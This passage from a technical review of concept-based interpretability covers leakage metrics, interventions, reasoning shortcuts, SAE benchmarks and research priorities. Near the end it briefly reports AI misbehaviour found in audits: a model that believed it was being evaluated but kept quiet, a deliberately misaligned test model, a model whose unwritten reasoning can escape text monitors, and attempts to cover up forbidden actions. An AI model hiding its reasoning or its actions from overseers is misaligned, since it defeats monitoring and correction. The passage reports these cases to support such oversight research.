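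| yes | yes | yes | 0.97 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.62 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.38 |
| no | no | no | 0.03 |

The true value of "black wings" carries no information about the bill, but the model's value for "black wings" determines the bill, so there is 1 bit of inter-concept leakage. The entropy of the answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the wings are black leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the true concept carries 0.31 bits. The model's value determines the answer and therefore carries all 0.81 bits, so the task leakage is the difference, 0.5 bits. The label predictor could output "yes" whenever this value exceeds 0.2, without using the bill concept.

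Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form. When the training loss gave little weight to the concepts, the values for the first concept followed the answer more closely than the concept itself.

### The procedure

1. Train a separate classifier on the true concept labels alone. If even a flexible classifier does badly, the concept list is incomplete.
2. Compute leakage scores on the numbers that the label predictor receives.
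3. Try to predict the answer from the concepts that should matter least.
4. Replace the model's concept values, first with its own rounded values and then with the true ones.
5. Hide parts of the picture and check which parts each concept value depends on.

### Scores based on information

Parisini and colleagues turn the two kinds of leakage into a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and an interconcept leakage score (ICL):

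CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

They then average over concepts and pairs. In the example, the CTL of "black wings" is 0.5/0.81 ≈ 0.6. If the model's value for "hooked bill" is exactly right, the ICL is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Unlike the definition of inter-concept leakage above, the ICL compares two of the model's values, so it can rise when both values contain the answer, even if neither contains the other concept.

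These scores can separate models that have the same accuracy. On one artificial image dataset, two models got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the concept values with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for the model whose accuracy fell. Across eight datasets and settings, the correlation with this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. It ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score, computed by training small networks to predict one concept from another's value.

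Leakage fell as the training loss gave more weight to the concepts, but it didn't reach zero. In 14 of 15 comparisons, it was higher when the concept list was incomplete. In 7 of 9 comparisons, it was higher when the label predictor was linear but the true rule was not. Choosing a simple label predictor because it is easy to interpret can therefore make the concepts harder to interpret.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

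I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

where C and Ĉ now contain all the concepts. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another from the true concepts and the model's values together, and comparing their losses. In the example, this measure is 0, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. If "hooked bill" were missing from the list, it would be 0.5 bits. It therefore detects information that the whole list lacks, while CTL and ICL also detect information that sits under the wrong name.

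On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the amount of leakage. They were less stable with more noise or less data, and a few were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) gave the most reliable estimates.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, predict the answer from irrelevant concepts. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each ℓ, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's values, then average the positive gaps between their F1 scores. Dividing by the largest possible average gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose the F1 scores for one, two and three concepts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with true values,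 and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with the model's values. The average gap is 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13. If the model's values gave perfect F1 scores, it would be 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33, so the score is 0.4. The test is easy to run, but a concept can be uncorrelated with the answer and still matter in combination with another.

### Replacing the concept values

If the label predictor uses the concepts as their names suggest, overwriting the concept values with correct ones (a concept intervention) should improve its answers.

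In the example with black wings, suppose a bird has a hooked bill and no black wings. The model's value for "black wings" is 0.38, so the label predictor correctly answers "yes". Setting "black wings" to its true value of 0 changes the answer to "no". The value already rounded to 0, but the intervention removed the information it carried about the bill. This affects a quarter of the pictures, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

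Parisini and colleagues consider such a fall sure evidence of leakage, but they don't take good results after interventions as evidence that there is no leakage. This makes their validation of the CTL and ICL scores less convincing, because it judges them by how well they predict the results of interventions.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested interventions on a synthetic benchmark with pictures of two fictional types of robot. A known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. They compared a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) with three variants. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, and ProbCBM uses a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM trains concept detection and answer prediction jointly. The concept list was one annotators might write after seeing the training pictures,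 so it named six types of foot and missed four that appeared only in the test pictures.

The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts the researchers replaced:

| Model | CTL | ICL | With the model's own rounded values | With true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
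| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Rounding the model's own concept values doesn't correct any errors in them, so any drop in performance must come from the information that rounding removed or from the unfamiliar form of the rounded values. The CBM's performance didn't drop, although its CTL was above zero. Its concept values contained extra information, but its label predictor, which had learned from true concept labels, didn't depend on that information.

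The test is especially informative for concepts that another model labelled. When CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplied the concept labels, the CBM lost 14.7 points with the supposedly true values and 11.3 with its own rounded values. Most of the loss therefore did not depend on which values the researchers supplied. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute that part to leakage. Some of it may be harmless, however, because rounding 0.62 to 1 also removes legitimate uncertainty about the wings.

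### A model that bypasses its concepts

ECBM had almost no leakage by either score, though Skirzyński and colleagues computed the scores from only one training run. ECBM predicts the answer from its encoding of the image and uses the concepts only after someone intervenes, so its concept values contained little extra information but also played no part in the original answer. When the researchers retrained ECBM without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy before any intervention rose by about 8 points.

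Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage in the model's internal representation instead, and got very different results for ECBM. On Shapes3D, a dataset of artificial scenes, they left some factors that affect the answer out of the concept list. They then measured how much the representation reduces the uncertainty about these factors that remains once the listed concepts are known. The average reduction was 47.1% for ECBM, 18.1% for a standard bottleneck model and 45.5% for an ordinary network. A leakage score is therefore informative only if it covers everything the label predictor uses.

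### Where in the picture a concept comes from

A model's prediction of "black wings" should depend on the part of the picture that shows the wings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites two studies that tested for this kind of dependence. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used heatmaps of the concept encoder to show that an accurate concept prediction need not rely only on the features that define the concept. Raman and colleagues (2025) showed that concept representations may not match where the concepts are located in the input.

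A locality test compares the model's value for "black wings" on the whole picture, with everything except the wings hidden, and with only the wings hidden. If the value is 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.5 with only the wings visible and 0.85 with the wings hidden, it depends mostly on other parts of the picture.

A model can predict a concept from the wrong part of the image without task leakage. If birds with black tails usually have black wings, a model may predict wing color from the tail, and the predicted value may carry no more information about the answer than the true wing color does. The explanation is still unreliable for a bird with a black tail and white wings. Conversely, a wing-color value that depends only on the wings can leak information about their shape. As with other deletion tests, it helps to repeat this one with a different fill for the deleted region.

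### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can also learn the wrong concepts without leaking information. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which a neural network predicts concepts and a fixed program computes the answer from them. The models are trained with correct answers but no concept labels. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still gives the right answers.

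Their example uses pairs of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. In all 20 training runs, the network learned to answer correctly, but in 11 of them it learned the digits swapped.

The leakage scores above would not detect this, because swapping the names of two values doesn't change their mutual information with anything. Interventions would detect it, because correcting one digit of a pair makes the answer wrong every time, and correcting the second makes it right again.

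Since the answers can't settle which reading is correct, a well-calibrated model should be uncertain. For a picture of a 0 followed by a 1, it should give probability 0.5 to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Most such models can't do this, because they treat the concepts as conditionally independent: they predict a separate probability for each concept from the picture and multiply them. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

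| Digits | Probability | With a = b = 0.5 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1 − a)b | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | a(1 − b) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | ab | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row can be 0 only if a or b is 0, and the first row can be 0 only if a or b is 1. The model therefore has to put all its probability on one reading, in which one digit is 0 and the other is 1. If its prediction for each digit is uncertain instead, the right answer gets a probability of only 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, except in extremely rare cases, independent models can't represent uncertainty among such readings.

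A network with one output for each of the four combinations can represent the 50–50 split, and one such network learned it. It needed a special loss that favours spreading probability evenly over all combinations that fit the answer, because ordinary training tends to settle on one combination even in flexible models. Another remedy is to average several independent models that have learned different readings.

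Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) questioned whether the independence assumption causes trouble in typical settings. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem Faronius and Dos Martires used as evidence contained no reasoning shortcuts. They agree that an independent model can represent the truth when the picture fully determines the concepts, but add that training isn't guaranteed to find it. Concept labels are the most reliable remedy, so the independence assumption is a less serious problem for a bottleneck model with labels for every concept.

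### Is leakage always harmful?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, for two main reasons. A person who reads the concept values can't tell what else the label predictor takes from them, and a person who changes a value may change hidden information as well. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed value, for instance 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The table compares a standard model with the strictest version of theirs. "Leaked" is the measure of unlisted factors described above, and the researchers had made every concept list incomplete on purpose:

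| Dataset | Leaked, standard | Leaked, strict | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a failure, because the concepts were predicted about as well as before and the answers relied less on hidden information. But the strict model is nearly useless for its task on the two artificial datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced the leakage.

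With a mild penalty on Shapes3D, 2.5% leakage remained and accuracy was 100%. The model had to predict the object's shape, which the units probably encoded directly. The leakage score for selected factors can therefore be low even when the answer comes almost entirely from hidden information.

#### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a list may omit "scales", which can be needed to recognise reptiles. A model restricted to the listed concepts can't use any other information in the picture about the answer. Since user studies suggest that people value accuracy above interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that practical models need some leakage, and that the goal should be to control it.

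The proposal divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here X is the picture, R contains all the remainders, and the subscript −i means all concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the remainders preserve all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Localization means that the overwritten part contains whatever information concept i adds about the answer, so that correcting the concept has the proper effect.

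To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the model's loss on the answer when every concept has its true value. In that situation the label predictor receives C and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so reducing this loss increases I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The derivation assumes that interventions leave the remainder intact and that the label predictor is flexible enough. It doesn't guarantee localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

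The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of their 112 concepts. A leaky model, which had 500 extra unlabelled units and was trained with the new loss, was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model whose label predictor had learned only from true concepts. The two detected the concepts about equally well (AUROC 0.937 and 0.939), and the leaky model also did better under interventions. Some leaky models trained without the new loss hardly responded to interventions. Even an ordinary network, trained with the new loss but without a separate loss for detecting concepts, responded to corrections of 22 chosen units.

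Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. With the new loss, the leaky model shared an average of 4.31 of them with the model trained on true concepts, compared with 2.01 without it. Two training runs of the model trained on true concepts shared about as many, 4.45. Interventions showed similar patterns on four other datasets. One of these had about 20 pictures per class, and most of the extra units had to be randomly switched off during training to prevent memorisation.

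#### The best reply

These experiments show that leakage does not necessarily make interventions fail. The robot benchmark provides some independent support. With the incomplete concept list, the CEM was more accurate than the standard model before any corrections (85.8% vs. 77.6%) and after all corrections (87.6% vs. 85.7%).

The case is weaker for explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, "even non-leaky CMs cannot fully explain their predictions", but an incomplete list prevents a model from explaining the correct answer, not its own. If the label predictor receives only concepts rounded to 0 or 1, anyone can recompute its answers from them, including its mistakes. This is impossible when the predictor also receives the 500 extra units, which raise accuracy by 26 points, a gain the listed concepts can't account for.

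The overlap of the largest weights doesn't remove this objection. If five concepts contribute 1 point each to a species' score and 500 unlabelled units contribute 0.02 each, the concepts fill the top five places but supply only 5 of the 15 points. To measure the unlabelled units' influence directly, one could swap their values between pictures while keeping the concepts fixed, and count how many answers change.

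Models may also fail to use leaked information on new kinds of input. The robot CEM's concept vectors for unseen foot types contained the foot's general shape, and a probe trained on those types predicted it with 99% accuracy. A probe trained only on familiar types was 30–90% accurate on the unseen ones, depending on the training run, and the CEM's label predictor made little use of the information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can harm interventions when the data change, but regards learned shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

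Parisini and colleagues, writing before Espinosa Zarlenga, take a stricter view. They consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based model if the true concepts don't predict the answer well enough and no further concepts are available. They also discuss adding unlabelled units, but warn that the model may rely on them so heavily that it bypasses the concepts. They add that there is still no general way to interpret such units in high-risk uses.

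The choice between these positions depends on what the model is for. People who want accurate answers that they can correct can accept leakage that passes the intervention tests, but anyone who has to justify a decision to the person it affects needs to know how much of the answer came from outside the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a design that could serve both, in which a separate unit holds all the information the listed concepts don't cover, so that the concept units contain only information about their concepts.

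## Checking whether the concepts are useful

Concepts can pass all the earlier checks and still be useless. For example, "striped" may have its own direction, reappear each time the network is retrained, and raise the zebra score by a known amount, yet help a user predict the classifier's mistakes no better than a few example photographs would. "Useful" can mean that the concepts are plausible building blocks for the network's own task, that they help a person, or that they beat simpler methods at a practical job. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others.

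### Could the network build its answer from these concepts?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They kept the network fixed and changed only the probe dataset, which is the set of labelled pictures used to produce the explanation. One probe dataset, ADE20k, had 19,733 pictures and the other, Pascal, had 10,103. In the simplest kind of explanation, a logistic regression predicts the network's answer from the concept labels, with a penalty that favours few concepts. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three of the scenes:

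| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A regression can choose only among labelled concepts, and it gives weight to those that occur with the answer in the labelled pictures. The results of other methods also depended on the dataset. NetDissect names single units of a network after the concept that best matches their activity. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two datasets, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. The researchers also compared the CAVs from the two datasets for 32 concepts. Each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset (the mean AUROC was 0.92 and 0.88), but the two vectors for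 the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08.

The researchers suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some of the difference may also be noise, which the researchers could have estimated by fitting each CAV separately on two halves of one dataset. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

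They then tested whether the concepts are simpler than the answer they explain, an assumption behind many explanations. If "toilet" and "bathtub" explain "bathroom", toilets and bathtubs should be easier for the network to recognise than bathrooms. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each concept on a network's activations and measured its average precision (the share of detections that are correct, averaged over detection thresholds). Rare things are harder to detect precisely, so they computed every score as if each concept or scene appeared in one picture in 365.

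The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). The researchers picked ten scenes at random, and for each, at least one of the five concepts that contributed most was harder to learn than the scene itself.

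These scores look worse than they are because the standard is harsh when a concept is rare. Suppose a detector finds 80% of toilets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other pictures. Only 18% of its detections are correct if one picture in 365 contains a toilet, but 92% are correct if 12% of pictures do. The comparison also favours the scenes because the network was trained on them directly, while the concepts were detected with only a linear classifier.

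Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if the concepts it uses are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network could use weak evidence of a toilet to raise its bathroom score. But their results remove the usual reason for presuming that the network detects objects first and scenes second. Anyone who claims that the network relies on toilets has to test that claim with counterfactual pictures.

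### Do the concepts help people?

The same researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants marked the concepts they could see in each of ten pictures. For each picture, the interface added up the weights of the marked concepts to score four scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as the prediction of the network's answer. The fourth group got no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

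| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would have given a score of 25%. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, because the researchers used only pictures for which the true concepts lead to the network's answer. The shortfall of about 35 points is therefore entirely due to people's mistakes in recognising concepts. On the same pictures, these explanations would have received a perfect score in a surrogate test like those described earlier.

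The advantage of eight concepts over example pictures was 4.8 percentage points, which is only about 0.18 standard deviations because individual scores varied widely. With about 31 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +18 points. So the study doesn't show that concepts help, though the benefit could still be substantial. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 460 people per group.

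Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Their evidence is indirect, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and they didn't measure performance with more than 32. They base the limit on the fall in recognition and on participants' stated preferences. When participants saw how many predictions explanations of different lengths got right, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The participants had little background in machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers might accept longer lists in return for accuracy. Still, a typical concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112 attributes, and many SAEs have tens of thousands of features, so most methods depend on a shortlist whatever the exact limit is.

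Showing that people understand concepts doesn't show that the concepts help them. Participants in the earlier studies of FaCT and ACE could make sense of the concepts, but neither study shows that the explanations let anyone do something they couldn't do before. Testing whether concepts help requires a task with a right answer and a comparison group that works without concepts. Ideally, a third group would get random concepts in the same layout, because having to inspect a picture closely may improve people's performance whatever concepts they are shown.

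### Steering and detection against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at making a language model write about it. The concepts, 500 for each test, came from the published labels of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half of the examples that contained the concept, and the Gemma model being tested wrote the other half, which was the same for every concept. Using the SAEs' own labels should have favoured the SAEs if the labels were accurate.

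For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A text with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method scores poorly if it leaves the text unchanged or turns it into nonsense about the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

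These are the averages over two layers of each model:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
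| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs at steering and did better on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Even the difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute, did better than the SAEs on 58.7% of concepts.

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from bad labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. When they instead used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, the gap to the difference in means shrank from 0.247 to 0.025. But these features steered no better, so bad labels can't fully explain the SAEs' poor steering. The linear probe also detected concepts well but steered poorly, and the contrast was greater, as one might expect from the earlier distinction between vectors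 for reading a concept and vectors for changing it.

The word-count baseline doesn't use the language model's activations, yet it reached a detection score of 0.914, probably because GPT-4o-mini tends to use the same words whenever it writes about a concept. An explanation that detects a concept well in such texts may therefore have found only what one could learn from the words alone.

### Better labels for the same features

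Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think that *AxBench* underrated SAEs, and they relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The people who write these posts tag them with topics such as "baseball". The relabelling works as follows:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature fires, and count the feature as present if this share exceeds a threshold.
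2. Compare the feature with each tag, using an F1 score adjusted so that common and rare tags are comparable.
3. Drop tags with too few posts (the cutoff is 50) and features with a low output score, Arad and colleagues' measure of whether a feature controls what the model writes.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They steered two layers of Gemma-2-9B with the resulting features. On several of the sites, the *AxBench* score was about as high as the one Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but still below prompting. The gap to prompting was much smaller on the concept rating alone. One of the layers was not used to develop the method, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation. The output score contributed only modestly, so features that matched a tag well usually also made the model write about it.

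The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s concepts. Prompting also did better on the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. The selection of features also matters, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched some tag, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and has to take whatever feature exists for it. If an SAE had good features for 50 out of 1,000 tags, the average over those 50 could be excellent, but a user with a randomly chosen tag would find a good feature only 5% of the time.

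They don't recommend SAEs for controlling deployed models, and describe feature steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage". They think steering is useful for testing labels: if amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" produces text about baseball, the label isn't just an accident of the dataset. Their results support using SAE features to explain models more than to control them, although the earlier evidence on side effects suggests that amplifying such a feature may change other things too.

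### Adding concepts to an existing set of tools

A method that does worse on average can still be useful if it does better on some tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether this is true of SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names. They trained five kinds of classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For the SAEs, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

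The "quiver of arrows" test simulates a user who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. The test is run with and without SAE probes among the methods, and the results are compared on new data. For example, suppose the best ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The user picks the SAE probe, so having SAEs available lowers the test AUROC by 0.02. Choosing the probe by its test score would hide this drop, because adding a method could then never lower the score.

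With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when they could be chosen. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might prevent overfitting. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful average gain at any setting. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse.

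Some of that failure came from features that were only accidentally related to the task. The probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature that a language model had described as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that another model rated most relevant raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 for this probe, and by 0.052 for a probe that detects whether a text answers a question. Readable features therefore made the probes easier to repair, although they hadn't made them better initially.

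Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a simple reason for these results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information than the activation, and in practice it contains less. This explains why SAEs don't do better when data are plentiful, but not why they also fail to do better with few examples, when finding the relevant information is the harder problem.

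Peng, Movva and colleagues write that, after these two evaluations, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced it would give SAE research lower priority. The team had also published its own negative results on downstream tasks.

### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern tasks in which the user names the concept in advance. To detect whether a text mentions dogs, for example, a user can collect texts about dogs and train a probe. This doesn't work for finding out what makes readers click on a headline, because the user doesn't yet know which concept to train a probe for. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the user can search them for those that predict clicks. The search may turn up a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the user didn't know predicted clicks.

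They give two successful examples from 2025. In one, researchers used SAE features to generate hypotheses about which concepts predict engagement with headlines or partisanship in speeches to Congress. In the other, Lindsey and colleagues studied which concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or after writing the first line of a poem.

The first example shows that a concept predicts clicks. This is a finding about headlines and readers, and it would be just as valuable if the language model did not use the concept. Only the second example concerns how a network works, so it needs the tests of effects described earlier.

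A search through thousands of candidates also produces false discoveries. If none of 10,000 features was related to clicks, about 100 would still reach p < 0.01. The user therefore has to test the selected concepts on headlines that were not used in the search.

A more serious objection is that other methods may also make such discoveries, so SAEs should be compared with them. Kantamneni and colleagues initially found SAEs promising for discovering spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. Another option is to ask a language model to propose concepts, as some builders of concept bottleneck models do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. If so, an analyst could look for concepts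 in the neurons without training a dictionary. A trained SAE should also do better than SAEs with frozen random parts, which came close to trained ones on several tests.

#### Descriptions instead of lists

Some of the clearest practical successes of 2026 came from a method that doesn't use a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The two copies are trained together, with a higher reward for a better reconstruction. The description replaces the feature strengths that an SAE would use.

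When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers also gave the method to automated agents that had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

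This supports Peng, Movva and colleagues' view that unsupervised methods are good for finding what nobody thought to look for, but it isn't evidence for SAEs in particular. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that a description is right. Training doesn't directly reward faithful or readable text. The second copy is also a powerful model, so it could pick up cues in the wording that a human reader would miss, much as the trained completeness surrogate could decode random concepts. The audit findings are credible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

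### Complete accounts and practical tools

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed it was being tested influenced this decision.

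Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Large dictionaries of concepts were meant to serve this aim. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account has proved hard to reach. Another is that the need is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more of what it does. Anthropic also needs to find the causes of past misbehaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on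 such tools, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

A change of priorities isn't experimental evidence, and a method that doesn't prove useful within 18 months may still be correct. But Lindsey led the study of poems and addition that Peng, Movva and colleagues cite as a success, so the change comes from someone who had believed in the approach.

### Choosing the task and the baseline first

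Someone who looks at the concepts first will be tempted to pick a task that suits them. The remedy is to settle the following points before opening the list:

1. Name the job and who will do it, and choose a score that would matter to that person.
2. Choose the simplest method that could do the same job with the same data, and give it as much tuning as the concepts get.
3. Decide how large an improvement would justify the extra work, and collect enough cases to detect it.
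4. Fix the rule for selecting features, and apply it without looking at the test data.
5. Report every task that was tried, including those where the baseline won.

The right baseline depends on the job:

| Job | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | A linear probe on the same activations, and word counts for text | AUROC on new data, including data from another source |
| Change what a model writes | A prompt, and the difference in means | A score that includes fluency and side effects |
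| Help a person predict the network's answers | Example pictures, and random concepts in the same layout | Accuracy and time |
| Find an unknown shortcut | A language model that sees only inputs and outputs, and single neurons | Share of deliberately planted shortcuts found |

For the last job, suppose a team plants a different shortcut, such as a date stamp or a lens artifact, in each of 20 copies of a classifier. Two groups of analysts get two hours per copy to find the shortcuts, one using concepts and the other using the baseline. If the concept group finds 14 shortcuts and the baseline group finds 13, the concepts have added little, even if all 14 explanations are convincing. If the baseline group finds only 5, the concepts are useful for this purpose, even if a linear probe would detect a date stamp better once someone thought to look for one.

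The fifth point matters because selective reporting can make almost any method look good. If Kantamneni and colleagues had published only the validation scores for the 14 tasks where SAE probes beat the other methods, the probes would have looked successful. But on the test data for those tasks, they did worse on average than the methods they replaced.
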